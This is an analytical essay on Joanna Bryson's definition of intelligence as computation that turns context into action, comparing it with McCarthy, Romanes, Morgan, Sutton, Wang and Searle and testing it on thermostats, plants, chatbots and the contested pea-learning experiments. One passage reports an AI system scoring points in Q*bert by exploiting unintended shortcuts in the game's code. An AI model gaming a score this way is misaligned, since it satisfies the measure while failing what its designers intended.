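# Intelligence as a Mapping from Context to Action

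## The definition and the terms it uses

Most definitions of intelligence start from human abilities people are proud of, such as reasoning, language and doing well on tests. A smaller group, common in artificial intelligence, starts from behaviour in a situation. These definitions call a system intelligent if it can turn what it detects about its circumstances into suitable action, and it doesn't initially matter whether the system is a person, a dog or a program. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson states this view plainly in *The Past Decade and Future of AI's Impact on Society* (2019), defining intelligence as "the capacity to do the right thing at the right time", provided that doing nothing would be worse.

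Bryson completes the definition by describing intelligence as "the subset of computation that transforms a context into action", where computation means the physical transformation of information, which takes time, space and energy. For this, Bryson says, a system must be able to perceive contexts for action, to act, and to associate the contexts with the actions. A security camera that nobody watches can only perceive, and a wind-up toy can only act. The association is the most interesting of the three capacities, since a system can perceive and act well but still connect the two badly.

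### A pan of milk

Someone is heating milk on a gas stove. The milk sits still for a few minutes, then steams, then rises up the sides of the pan. If they turn the gas down in the first minute, the milk stays cold, and if they turn it down ten seconds too late, it boils over.

The cook is an *agent*, which means any system that perceives and acts, conscious or not. The *environment* is everything the agent interacts with: the pan, the flame, the milk, and whatever makes spilt milk count as a failure. The *world state* is how things actually are, including the temperature at the bottom of the pan, and the cook has no access to most of it. The *context* is what she can detect and respond to: the steam, the sound, the height of the froth, and her memory of lighting the gas four minutes ago. An *action* is a change that an agent makes in its surroundings or in its own behaviour, such as turning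 the knob. The *mapping* is the rule that determines which action follows each context. Researchers who train systems by reward call it a policy.

The context has to include memory. Someone heating water who wants to know if there is time to fetch a cup has to remember when they lit the gas, because the surface looks as still after four minutes, when it is too late, as it does after one.

AI textbooks write the mapping as a function. In the version that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig made standard in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a percept is whatever the agent's sensors deliver at one moment, and the *agent function* takes the whole history of percepts so far to an action:

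$f : P^* \to A$

Here $P$ is the set of possible percepts, $P^*$ is the set of all finite sequences of them, and $A$ is the set of actions. If the agent acts partly at random, the function instead gives $\pi(a \mid h)$, the probability of each action $a$ after history $h$.

Even in the kitchen example, the number of possible mappings grows quickly. Suppose the cook can tell three percepts apart (still, steaming, rising) and has two actions (leave it, turn it down). If she goes only by what she sees now, there are $2^3 = 8$ possible mappings. If she goes by her last two looks, there are nine contexts and $2^9 = 512$ mappings. Most of them are terrible. For example, under one of the original eight, she turns the gas down while the milk is still and leaves it alone once the milk starts to rise.

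No real agent keeps its whole history. If $c(h)$ is whatever the agent retains of history $h$ and can respond to, then $f(h) = g(c(h))$, where $g$ maps contexts to actions. Bryson's "context" is $c(h)$. When two histories leave the agent in the same context, it responds the same way to both, or with the same probability of each response, however different the world states behind them are.

The function describes the agent's outward behaviour but leaves out the *procedure*, the steps by which the agent gets from context to action. Many procedures can compute the same function. For example, two cooks may both turn down the heat when they see milk froth, one after thinking about what heat does to milk proteins and the other out of habit.

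The mapping $f : P^* \to A$ also doesn't determine which actions are *right*. The terrible rule above maps contexts to actions too, so it satisfies the second half of Bryson's definition. Only the first half, with the words "right" and "worse", excludes it. Bryson doesn't comment on this difference between the halves. The easiest way to reconcile them is to read the second half as a description of what kind of thing intelligence is, and the first half as a description of what it has to be good for. This reading requires a standard for judging actions. In the kitchen, the cook supplies it, because she wants hot milk and a clean stove. In general, the standard has to come with the environment, which is why the list of terms above makes scoring part of the environment.

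Bryson takes "doing nothing" to mean making no change in behaviour, so a driver who keeps her foot on the accelerator as the light turns red is doing nothing. For the first three minutes, the cook's best choice is to leave the milk alone, which is also doing nothing, so under the clause as written the cook's patience is not an exercise of intelligence. Applying the clause moment by moment therefore gives a result that seems wrong. The problem goes away if the capacity belongs to the mapping as a whole, because the same rule returns "leave it" at minute two and "turn it down" at minute four, and a cook who fiddled with the knob throughout would have a worse rule.

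Bryson calls a system *cognitive* if it can modify its own intelligence by learning new contexts, new actions or new links between them. A cook who scalds the milk one day and watches it more closely the next is cognitive in this sense. Bryson counts plants and mechanical thermostats as intelligent but not cognitive. She grants that "cognitive" is closer to what people ordinarily mean by "intelligent".

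### McCarthy and Winston

The closest definition comes from John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence". *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007) defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world" and adds that people, many animals and some machines have it in varying kinds and degrees.

By "computational part", McCarthy excludes the other things that achieving goals takes, such as arms, money, luck and equipment. A cook who breaks her wrist can achieve less than before, but on his definition she is exactly as intelligent. Bryson's position on this case is less clear. The injury is irrelevant if intelligence is a subset of computation, but it seems to matter if intelligence requires the capacity to act, at least when the cook has no other way of acting. The word "goals" also gives an explicit standard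 for judging the action, which "the right thing" only implies.

McCarthy gave a one-line definition of intelligence, but he answered "Not yet" to the question of whether there is a solid definition that doesn't depend on human intelligence, because nobody could characterise in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent. Bryson's definition gives an answer of sorts, that they are the procedures that take contexts to actions, but this is probably not the answer McCarthy wanted. He thought of intelligence as a collection of mechanisms, only some of which researchers understood, so he refused to give a yes-or-no answer about whether a given machine is intelligent. He called a program "somewhat intelligent" if it performed impressively on a task that needed only well-understood mechanisms.

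Bryson credits two sources, one of which is the 1984 edition of Patrick Winston's textbook *Artificial Intelligence*. Winston, who directed the AI laboratory at MIT for many years, described AI as the study of the computations that make it possible to perceive, reason and act. (Other authors usually quote that line from his third edition, published in 1992.) Bryson's definition also includes perceiving and acting, but it replaces reasoning with association. This is a large change, because reasoning suggests premises and steps, while an association can be as simple as a wire from a sensor to a switch. Winston was also describing a field of research, and researchers can study the computations behind perceiving, reasoning and acting without holding that any one of them amounts to intelligence.

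### What Romanes wrote

Bryson's other source is the study of animals, but the attribution is wrong. The chapter with the full definition cites a dictionary of animal behaviour that E. M. Barrows published in 2000, with the note "attributed to Romanes 1883". George John Romanes was a British naturalist and a friend of Darwin's. *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bryson, 2019), a chapter from the same year that introduces the subject to lawyers, cites Romanes's book directly and omits the dictionary. It shortens the definition to doing the right thing at the right time and describes it as exceedingly well established.

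At the end of his introduction to *Animal Intelligence* (1882), Romanes defines reflex action as adjustment without mind, produced by inherited nervous machinery, and instinct as reflex action with consciousness added. Reason or intelligence is the faculty at work in "the intentional adaptation of means to ends", and he takes it to imply "conscious knowledge of the relation between means employed and ends attained". He treats reason and intelligence as one faculty but uses "intelligence" for its lower degrees, because crediting an oyster with reason sounded odd to him.

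A creature could therefore do the right thing at the right time all its life without being intelligent in Romanes's sense, and he describes some that do. Certain jellyfish crowd into a beam of light and follow it when it moves. The small crustaceans they eat also gather in the light, so jellyfish that swim towards it get fed. Romanes attributes this behaviour to a reflex built by natural selection. On Bryson's definition it is a very clear case of intelligence, because the light is a context, swimming towards it is an action, the reflex links the two, and a jellyfish that stays put fares worse.

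Through a microscope, Romanes watched a small rotifer, an animal with a pair of forceps on its tail, clamp itself to a much larger one. The larger rotifer held on to a piece of weed and thrashed about for several minutes until it flung the small one off. Romanes thought this looked as much like intelligent action as anything could. He still did not count it as evidence of conscious determination, because nothing showed that such animals learn.

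Romanes used learning as his test for consciousness because consciousness cannot be observed directly from outside. He thought the nervous process was the same in kind whether or not consciousness went with it, so an observer needed some outward sign. The sign he chose was whether an animal makes new adjustments, or alters old ones, as a result of its own experience. A dog that eats meat when it smells meat might be acting on reflex alone, but a dog that has learned to wait for a certain word gives the same kind of evidence of a mind that another person gives. Romanes noted that the test cannot rule consciousness out, since an animal that fails to learn may still have some dim consciousness that never shows.

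Bryson's definition doesn't quite match Romanes's, even if we read her citation charitably, as keeping the fit between behaviour and circumstances, which anybody can observe, and dropping consciousness, which nobody can. Without consciousness, Romanes's definition describes learning, which Bryson calls "cognitive". Her "intelligent" also covers reflexes, which Romanes was trying to separate from intelligence. Her citation is stranger still because Romanes's definition includes both consciousness and intention, and in the lawyers' chapter she objects that manifestos complicate the definition of intelligence with sentience, consciousness and intentionality in order to evade regulation or responsibility.

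A generation after Romanes, the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan offered a better precursor to the definition, one that left out the conscious knowledge Romanes had required. Writing in Encyclopædia Britannica's *Intelligence in Animals* (1911), Morgan quoted Romanes's definition and found the phrase about conscious knowledge ambiguous. His example was a chick a day or two old that pecks at every small thing it sees and, after a few trials, leaves the nasty caterpillars alone. Romanes would surely have called that intelligent, but Morgan doubted that the chick needs to know how its means relate to its ends. He thought it enough that the sight of the caterpillar has come to carry a meaning for behaviour. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, he had already used "intelligent" for adaptation that involves no perception of relations, and held that a dog that does perceive them displays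 something more than intelligence.

Morgan also described an experiment that fits the language of mappings fairly well. Alexander Hill taught his fox terrier to open the side door of a large box by lifting a latch. The box was always empty, and someone rewarded the dog by hand with a piece of biscuit. Hill then put a warm chop bone inside, left the box in a courtyard with nobody near it, and watched from a window. The terrier did not immediately use its trick. A person would see that the latch is what matters in both situations, but the dog seems to have treated them as two contexts, one with people offering biscuit and one with no people and the smell of chop, and to have learned an action only for the first.

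Morgan's example of the chick is close to Bryson's definition. It has a context, an action and a link between them, and it doesn't depend on what the chick knows about the link. But the chick learned the link, and neither Morgan nor Romanes called a response intelligent if experience never changes it, so Bryson's definition is broader than theirs.

A definition can be sound even if it is traced to the wrong source. Bryson says in the fuller chapter that her definitions are not in universal use and that she chose them for clarity, which is a good reason to choose a definition. But Romanes is not evidence that this one is "exceedingly well established", so it has to be judged by its usefulness. That depends partly on which systems it covers, which of the computations inside them it includes, and whether the resulting collection deserves its own word. It also depends on what "more intelligent"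 means under the definition. A mapping has an entry for every context the agent can meet, so if one cook is better with milk and another with eggs, the definition as it stands offers no way to rank them.

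## What the definition counts as intelligent, and what it leaves out

Bryson accepts that thermostats and plants are intelligent under her definition. Some readers will think this shows the definition is wrong. That is easier to judge after applying the definition to a wider range of systems than she does. This means asking whether each system detects anything, whether it acts, whether something in it links detection to action, and whether the result is better than making no change.

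### From a rock to a chatbot

A rock that rolls down a hillside when rain washes away the soil beneath it doesn't count as intelligent, even if we call the missing soil a context and the rolling an action. Rolling is neither right nor wrong, because nothing is at stake for the rock. The rock also has no internal link between context and action that could have been different. In a thermostat, an electrician can change that link by swapping two wires so that cold turns the heating off, and the sensor and the boiler will both still work. Bryson doesn't propose testing for a changeable link, but the test fits her decision to list association as a separate capacity. David Poole and Alan Mackworth draw a similar line in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*. They call the wind and rain that erode a landscape an agent, but arguably not a computational agent,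 which is one whose decisions we can break down into primitive operations that a physical device can carry out.

A thermostat barely counts as intelligent under this definition. It distinguishes two contexts (too cold, warm enough) and has two actions (heating on, heating off), which gives four possible mappings. Two of them ignore the temperature, one heats the house only when it is already warm, and the last, which working thermostats use, heats it only when it is too cold.

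A plant that turns towards light also counts as intelligent under this definition. When light comes from one side, the hormone auxin builds up on the shaded side of the stem, the cells there grow longer, and the stem bends towards the light. The link between light and bending could have been different, because in roots the same hormone slows growth. A seedling in the shade gets less light if it keeps growing straight, so bending is better than doing nothing.

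A pocket calculator computes when it turns 7 × 8 into 56, but whether it is intelligent depends on whether displaying "56" is an action. Bryson notes that machine vision and speech recognition are standard examples of AI, even though people don't usually see their outputs as actions. She counts them because they extend capacities related to natural intelligence. By that reasoning, the calculator is part of a larger system in which the person who presses the keys also does the acting. But if an action is any change a system makes in its surroundings, then displaying the digits is an action, and the calculator counts as intelligent on its own. The multiplication alone doesn't count on either reading, because if the display broke, the circuit would still multiply but no context would lead to an action.

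A more uncomfortable case is a program that proves theorems on a computer with no screen, printer or network connection. The definition excludes it, however deep the theorems are. Poole and Mackworth accept this sort of result, since they say their own definition is not for intelligent thought and the role of thought is to affect action. But plugging in a printer would make the program intelligent without changing how it searches for proofs. One could avoid this by treating the choice of which lemma to try next as an action, with the lemmas proved so far as its context. Nearly every program would then qualify, though, and Bryson says that intelligence is a strict subset of computation. It seems better to accept that the definition excludes the program when it has no output.

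The definition counts a sleeping person as intelligent because it is about a capacity, and people keep capacities they aren't using. Someone who speaks French can still speak it while she is silent. The mapping also covers sleep, which is part of the sleeper's context. She pulls up the blanket when she gets cold and wakes when the smoke alarm sounds. A patient under general anaesthesia is harder to classify, because for an hour or two almost nothing that happens to her leads to any action. She is more like an unplugged thermostat, which has all its wiring but can't respond. People would ordinarily still call her intelligent, but she meets the definition only if "capacity" includes capacities that someone else has to restore.

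A chatbot fits the definition more easily. Its percepts are the text of the conversation so far and its actions are further text, so the function $f : P^* \to A$ describes it almost literally. Its text can also have consequences, for example when someone asks about a rash and then decides whether to see a doctor. So a chatbot that gives suitable answers is intelligent under this definition, and nobody has to settle whether it is "really" intelligent underneath. Poole and Mackworth argue that an agent that behaves intelligently is intelligent, so intelligence cannot be faked. They compare it to a tsunami made by exploding a bomb in the ocean, which would be artificial but still a real tsunami.

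### Can a pea plant learn?

Bryson applies her other label, "cognitive", only to systems that can learn, and she says that plants can't. *Learning by Association in Plants* (Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues, 2016) had reported learning in pea seedlings three years before her chapter appeared.

The experimenters trained 45 seedlings in the dark, each in its own Y-shaped pipe. Three times a day for three days, a small fan blew down one arm of the pipe for 90 minutes. An hour after the fan started, a blue light came on for 60 minutes. The light was always in the same arm as the fan for some seedlings and always in the opposite arm for the others. The experimenters kept changing which arm the fan blew down, so the fan was the only reliable clue to where the light would appear. By the fourth day the seedlings had grown to within about a centimetre of the fork. The experimenters then gave 26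 of them the fan without the light and left the other 19 undisturbed in the dark.

All 19 undisturbed seedlings grew into the arm where the light had last shone. For the other 26, the experimenters placed the fan so that it predicted light in the opposite arm. Eight of the 13 trained with the fan and light together grew towards the fan, and nine of the 13 trained with them apart grew away from it. In a second experiment, with 83 seedlings, the experimenters varied the time of training within the plants' daily cycle. In the group trained during its daytime, 11 of the 18 tested seedlings followed the fan. The groups trained partly or wholly outside their daytime showed no learning.

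Gagliano and colleagues found clear differences between the seedlings that got the fan and those that didn't (p = 0.0027 and p = 0.0017 in the first experiment). The fan might have led the seedlings to grow where they had learned to expect light, or it might have disrupted their growth towards the last light, so that they went either way at random. If they grew at random, about half would have ended up in the "learned" arm. In the first experiment 17 out of 26 did, and chance alone would produce a result at least that high about one time in twelve. Adding the daytime group gives 28 out of 44, for which the figure is about one in twenty. So the evidence that the seedlings followed the fan is much weaker than the evidence that the fan affected them. Gagliano and colleagues had checked that the fan was a neutral cue, using 30 seedlings with a light in both arms, but those seedlings had no preferred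 direction for a fan to disrupt.

Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the experiment with more plants and stricter scoring. In the original, the person who had set up the test wrote down the results while a colleague scored the plants. Markel shuffled the plants and had them scored by someone who had no other part in the experiment. The tested plants didn't differ significantly from controls, whether the fan and light were together (61 tested, 60 controls, p = 0.335) or apart (42 tested, 40 controls, p = 0.387).

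Markel's controls had only a slight tendency to grow towards the last light, whereas the original controls had done so every time. It is hard to show that a plant has learned to associate a fan with light if it barely responds to the light. Markel also used a different variety of pea, because the original one wasn't available, and lost about 40% of the plants because they grew too fast or too slowly.

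Gagliano's team replied in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* (2020) that Markel's set-up was unsuitable for testing associative learning, since the light didn't reliably produce a response. They suspected that stray light had leaked between the mazes, which stood close together in a small growth cabinet. In *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'* (2020), Markel conceded that there had been more background light, but argued that the light inside each maze was far brighter. Markel found the original controls more surprising, because an hour of light barely starts the bending in thale cress seedlings, and the pea seedlings had also had light from the opposite direction. Markel added that the failure to replicate the result doesn't rule out learning in plants.

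Nobody seems to have settled the matter since. FORRT's *Learning by Association in Plants*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists only Markel's attempt and records it as failed. *Debunking a myth*, a critique of claims about plant consciousness, cites a review that found mixed results in older conditioning studies, mostly from the 1960s, and no replications of the positive ones. *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants* reports that after plants had received ultrasound and drought together, one stimulus could produce the gene expression that normally follows the other. It presents this as confirming the pea result, but it measured gene activity in tomatoes and did not test whether peas follow a fan.

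Bryson's "cannot" is therefore stronger than the evidence supports, though nobody has convincingly refuted it by demonstrating associative learning. Simpler kinds of learning may be a bigger problem for her claim. Rosciglione (2026), in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, describes experiments on *Mimosa pudica*, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. After repeated harmless disturbance, the plants folded their leaves less and less, and the reduced response lasted for prolonged periods. If that is habituation, experience has weakened a link between a context and an action, and the mimosa would count as cognitive under Bryson's wording.

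Rosciglione warns that a lasting trace of the past isn't enough for learning. Some plants flower only after a cold spell, so they must retain some trace of the winter, but the rule "flower after a winter" never changes. In the notation $f(h) = g(c(h))$, $c$ is what the agent retains of its history, which includes the memory of winter. Learning would have to change $g$, the rule that maps contexts to actions. This distinction is hard to apply because $f$ takes the whole history as its input, so we can describe any learner as following one fixed rule with a very long memory.

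Chatbots have the same problem. Suppose a chatbot's weights, the numbers set by training, don't change while people use it. If someone teaches it an invented word at the start of a conversation, it can still use the word correctly later. Its behaviour shows that it has learned an association that lasts until the conversation ends, but by the measure of its weights it has learned nothing. "Cognitive" has a clear meaning only once someone has said where the context stops and the mapping starts.

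### Who decides what is right

The verdicts above relied on different standards: the householder's comfort for the thermostat, growth and survival for the plant, and correct arithmetic for the calculator. Bryson's definition doesn't say which standard determines "the right thing", and an action can be right by one standard and wrong by another.

Natural selection works well enough as the standard for a pea. For people it gives strange results, since a couple who use contraception successfully would usually be doing the wrong thing. The designer's intentions seem to suit machines better, but designers don't always build in what they intend. Frasca-Spada, in *Stream-of-consciousness thoughts on language and AI*, describes an AI system that piled up points in the old computer game Q*bert with moves that looked random to expert players. The moves exploited an unintended consequence of shortcuts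 in the game's original code. They were the right moves at the right time if judged by the score, but not if judged by what people mean by playing Q*bert well.

McCarthy's definition, the "ability to achieve goals", suggests judging a system by its own goals, so we need to know which systems have goals. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, took up this question in a 2016 post. According to Matuschak's summary in *Rich Sutton*, he borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that whether a system has a goal depends on the stance an observer takes towards it. The resident of a house does best to think of the thermostat as trying to keep the temperature steady, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its parts, and neither is mistaken. Sutton amended his definition in 2020, and mkschleg quotes it in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*. It describes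 a goal-achieving system as one "more usefully understood in terms of outcomes than in terms of mechanisms."

This excludes the rock, because saying that it wants to reach the valley adds nothing to what we know from gravity and the slope, and wrongly suggests that a rock stuck behind a tree will find a way round. But someone who knows nothing about a thermostat's wiring can predict that the heating will come on if told that the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees, whether the cold comes from an open window or a change in the weather.

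One objection is that usefulness depends on the observer. Engineers who learned enough about a machine might find it more useful to describe its mechanism, and the machine would then lose its goals without having changed. Dennett answered this by imagining Martians who could predict everything a stockbroker did from physics alone. He argued that they would foresee every movement of his fingers but miss the fact that he was placing an order for shares and could have done it with different movements. That pattern exists whether or not anyone needs it to make predictions. This is a good reason to think that goals don't depend only on the observer, although it goes further than Sutton's wording, which mentions only usefulness.

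Sutton's test also doesn't determine which goal to ascribe when several fit. "Keep the room at 20 degrees" and "keep the sensor at 20 degrees" describe a thermostat equally well until someone puts a lamp next to it. The lamp warms the sensor, so the heating stays off while the room gets cold. The resident says the thermostat is doing the wrong thing, and the technician says it is working perfectly. They agree on the facts but apply different standards. So a claim that something is intelligent should come with a standard. Once people have agreed on one, how well the system meets it is a question of fact.

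### When doing nothing is just as good

The clause about doing nothing sets a minimum for whatever standard people choose. Let $V(\pi)$ be the score that a mapping $\pi$ can expect in some environment, and let $\pi_0$ be the mapping that carries on unchanged. The clause then requires that

$V(\pi) > V(\pi_0)$

The definition excludes a doorstop because it does its job without ever changing its action. It also excludes a faulty lawn sprinkler that turns on when it detects rain, because a sprinkler that stayed off would waste less water. The minimum is low, though. A cook who turns down the gas late and lets half the milk boil over still meets it, because never turning down the gas would be worse.

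The clause also excludes systems whose actions make no difference, which is more awkward. If the boiler runs out of oil, the thermostat still detects the cold and closes its switch, but the room gets no warmer than it would if the switch had stayed open. Applied strictly, the clause implies that the thermostat stops being intelligent when the oil runs out, even though nothing inside it has changed. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence is a kind of computation. The best fix is probably to judge the mapping by how well it would do across the environments it is meant for, or evolved in, but then someone has to specify those environments.

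### Is the definition too wide?

A critic can accept all of these classifications and still object that a word covering both thermostats and physicists isn't much use. Several researchers have proposed stricter definitions.

The computer scientist Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. This definition excludes a calculator, which already has everything it needs for any sum it accepts, and a mechanical thermostat, which never adapts. It includes a physicist working on an unsolved problem, because she doesn't know enough, has limited time, and has to improve as she works.

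Crosby and Shevlin (2020) agree with much of this in their reply, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*. They point out that an organism with simple goals in a stable environment, such as a nematode worm or a shellfish that stays in one place, can thrive on simple strategies. They call this the approach of a "Resilient Idiot". Success at tasks is therefore not enough for intelligence. But they think Wang's definition risks excluding a "Resilient Expert", a system with enough knowledge and backup methods to solve whatever problems it meets. It would be odd to deny that such a system is intelligent just because it never runs short of either, and they suggest giving success at tasks a slightly larger role in the definition.

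In *Defining Intelligence* (2024), the psychologists Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai define intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve novel goals successfully, through perception and cognition in people and through computation in machines. By this definition, a cook who has heated milk a thousand times shows expertise when she does it on her usual stove, and intelligence when she has to use a camping stove she has never seen before. Gignac and Szodorai concluded that the AI systems of the time gave better evidence of achievement and expertise than of intelligence, because developers trained and tested them on similar material.

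Part of this dispute is about labels, since Wang calls a system intelligent in roughly the cases where Bryson would call it cognitive. But the definitions also classify some real cases differently. In 1957 William Scoville and Brenda Milner described a patient, known as H.M., who could form almost no lasting new memories after brain surgery. His IQ score was 104 before the operation and 112 after it. He could still adapt from one minute to the next, so he isn't a clean counterexample to Wang's definition, but he shows that a person can lose most of the capacity to learn and keep much of what people usually call intelligence. This fits Bryson's definition easily, because H.M. kept most of his mapping from context to action and lost much of his ability to change it.

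The main reply to the objection that the definition is too broad is that intelligence comes in degrees. Poole and Mackworth take this view and list what goes into intelligence, including acting appropriately given one's goals and limitations, weighing long-term as well as short-term consequences, learning from experience, and staying flexible when the environment or the goals change. A thermostat does the first of these in one tiny domain and none of the others. If this view is right, Wang, like Gignac and Szodorai, describes a high degree of intelligence rather than a separate ingredient of it.

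A wide definition also means that nobody has to find the point in evolution, or in the history of computing, at which intelligence suddenly appeared. Frasca-Spada likes the consequence that we are surrounded by non-human intelligence that we routinely fail to recognise. But she also worries that this is "intelligence by the kilo", and that it leaves out things like Shakespeare's sonnets and Donatello's statues. The definition does technically cover them, since writing a sonnet is an action in a context, but nobody can state the standard by which it was the right action.

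The argument from degrees has a drawback. If nearly everything that senses and acts is a little intelligent, we learn almost nothing by calling something intelligent, and the useful question is how intelligent it is.

### Consciousness, understanding and moral status

Under Bryson's definition, a system can be intelligent without being conscious, understanding what it does, or having any claim to good treatment. She left these out deliberately, and the pea experiments show why it is useful to keep them separate from intelligence. Romanes took learning from experience as his sign of consciousness, so if the pea result were replicated, pea plants would count as conscious by his test. Bryson would only have to move them from "intelligent" to "intelligent and cognitive". Markel also separates learning from consciousness, noting that a system can learn without phenomenal consciousness, meaning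 without there being something it is like to be that system.

Moral status and intelligence also don't always go together. Everyone agrees that a newborn baby matters morally, though it can do very little about its circumstances. Throwing away a thermostat doesn't wrong it, even though it responds to changes in temperature.

Bryson has practical reasons too. She thinks people mistakenly expect intelligent machines to want what people want. In her account, the desire to dominate others or to be accepted by a group comes from our evolutionary history as social apes, and no amount of intelligence produces it by itself. She points out that machines already beat people at arithmetic and chess without having developed any ambition. This supports the modest claim that skill doesn't have to bring ambition with it, but it can't show that machines will never acquire troublesome goals in some other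 way, such as from how people train them.

She also wants responsibility to stay with people. Somebody designed each artefact and decided what information it gets and what it can do, and in her view even a random element in its control system is the designer's deliberate choice. In the Carnegie Council interview *Is AI Just an Artifact?* (2024), she said that people can enjoy AI as they enjoy novels, whose characters they love while knowing they are invented. But they need to know that AI is an extension of corporate intelligence and not something they could be friends with. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2018), she argued that societies determine the moral status of machines rather than discover it, because they make both their machines and their ethical systems. She concluded that people shouldn't build machines to which they would owe something, although they could.

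The definition alone is not enough to support this last argument. Leaving consciousness out of the meaning of "intelligence" doesn't show that intelligent machines lack consciousness. Many philosophers would say that if a machine could suffer, its suffering would matter whatever its designers had decided, and Bryson's definition gives no reason to think otherwise. Under the definition, we can't infer from a machine's intelligence alone whether it suffers.

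Critics mind most that the definition leaves out understanding. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who reads no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he copies out answers that make perfect sense to them. He understands none of it, and Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding. Searle's main target was a set of programs for answering questions about stories, although Frasca-Spada describes his paper as a reply to McCarthy, who had written in 1979 that even thermostats "can be said to have beliefs". Searle did quote that remark with scorn.

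Under Bryson's definition the room is intelligent, since it detects questions and responds with suitable answers. Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023) defend this kind of definition in *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*. They argue that philosophy, psychology and cognitive science have taken their ideas of intelligence from natural creatures, so these fields can't supply a definition rigorous enough for artificial systems, and a purely functional one is needed. A critic like Searle would answer that when we call a student intelligent, we mean that she understands why her answer is right. On this view, leaving out understanding makes the definition easier to test, but it no longer describes what people were asking about.

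The strength of that answer depends on what the critic means by "grasping". A student who has memorised a proof will get stuck when the teacher changes the problem, while one who understands it will probably cope. The definition already includes this kind of understanding, because the second student does the right thing in more contexts. If the critic means something that would make no difference to behaviour in any context, the definition leaves it out, and the critic has to explain why intelligence needs it when "consciousness" could be a better name for what is missing.

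"Understanding" can also refer to the procedure a system uses. McCarthy said that chess programs reached grandmaster level by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding", examining vastly more positions than any human player does. Critics who use the word this way don't need to mention consciousness. They object that a system could make all the right moves by a method that deserves little credit, such as looking them up in an enormous table, and that under a definition based only on contexts and actions, that system is as intelligent as a player who worked them out.

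## Which computations are intelligent

Bryson calls intelligence a subset of computation, meaning that all intelligence is computation but some computation isn't intelligence. Computation that isn't intelligence is easy to find. Suppose a railway has two identical computers for controlling its signals. Both receive the same readings from the track and run the same program, but only one is wired to the signals. Nothing uses the spare's output unless the first one breaks down.

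The spare computer does as much computing as the one in charge, but its results never change a signal, so under Bryson's definition only the computer in charge is intelligent. If that computer fails and a relay connects the spare to the signals, the spare becomes intelligent without any change to its processor. Whether a computation belongs to Bryson's subset therefore depends on what it is connected to, not on how it proceeds. Many ordinary words work this way. For example, a piece of metal is a key because it opens some lock, so an exact copy on a planet without locks wouldn't be a key.

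If the spare has the capacity to run the signals because the relay could connect it at any moment, then the theorem prover without a printer also has the capacity to act, unless we specify how readily available the missing connection must be.

### What computation costs

Bryson explains in the chapter for lawyers that computation takes time, space and energy, because information always exists in some physical form, such as light, sound or a material. People can trade these against each other. Two computers take up twice the space of one and draw twice the power while they run, but they can do a job in just over half the time. It takes more than half because splitting the work and recombining the results takes some effort too.

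If one machine takes time $T$ at power $P$, and sharing the job among $n$ machines adds an overhead of $h$ to the running time, then the job takes $T/n + h$ and the total energy is

$nP(T/n + h) = PT + nPh$

A job that takes one 200-watt machine 100 seconds uses 20,000 joules. Splitting the job between two such machines, with two seconds of overhead, cuts the time to 52 seconds but raises the energy used to 20,800 joules. Bryson saw no evidence that quantum computers would fundamentally change this. She expected them to save time and space, but in 2019 their energy use looked enormous.

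Bryson concludes that "no one is really ever that smart", because it is physically impossible to think of everything. For example, someone with 20 errands can do them in about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ different orders. A computer that checked a billion orders a second would need 77 years to check them all. A second computer would halve that time, but two more errands would multiply it by 462. People settle on a decent order in a minute or so by ignoring nearly all the possibilities. Researchers who study bounded optimality look for the best program that a given machine can run within such limits.

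In *Intelligence as Computation*, the roboticist Oliver Brock (2024) draws a similar lesson from movement. He points out that even for planning a polygon's path among polygonal obstacles, nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. Yet animals routinely find their way between obstacles. Brock therefore thinks researchers should ask which large and useful group of cases a system can solve with reasonable effort, rather than how it could solve every case.

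Bryson argues that much of intelligence consists of exploiting computation already done by evolution, by other people or by the agent itself. A cook who turns down the gas when the milk rises doesn't have to work out the physics of foam, because someone once told her to watch for it. This makes it hard to say how much computation went into her action. The total could cover only the second she took to react, or it could also include the trial and error of the generations before her.

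Bryson also concludes that an algorithm by itself isn't intelligent. An algorithm is a list of instructions, and she compares it to a strand of DNA, which can't reproduce on its own. A chess program printed in a book doesn't play chess, and a chatbot doesn't respond while its weights sit on an unplugged disk. The function $f : P^* \to A$ is abstract too, so it uses no resources and does nothing until a physical system computes it.

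### Does a rock compute?

All of this assumes that we can tell which physical processes are computations. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument that we can't, because every ordinary physical object runs every program of a certain kind. If he was right, we learn very little when someone says that intelligence is computation.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument in detail. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a list of states and a rule for which state comes next. Take one that alternates between two states, A and B, and watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation and gravity keep altering the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Call its condition during the first minute $s_1$, during the second $s_2$, and so on up to $s_7$. Now define two broader states:

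$a = s_1 \text{ or } s_3 \text{ or } s_5 \text{ or } s_7, \qquad b = s_2 \text{ or } s_4 \text{ or } s_6$

Over the seven minutes, the rock goes through the sequence *abababa*, which matches the automaton exactly. The same trick works for any automaton that takes no input, since we can group the rock's states however we like.

Chalmers replies that running a program also involves what *would* happen in other circumstances. If someone had kicked the rock at 12:03, it might never have reached $s_4$, whereas a working machine moves reliably from A to B. The automaton may also have rules for states that didn't come up, such as "from C, go to D", and nothing in the rock corresponds to those. Putnam has therefore matched the rock to only one run of the machine, which computer scientists call a trace.

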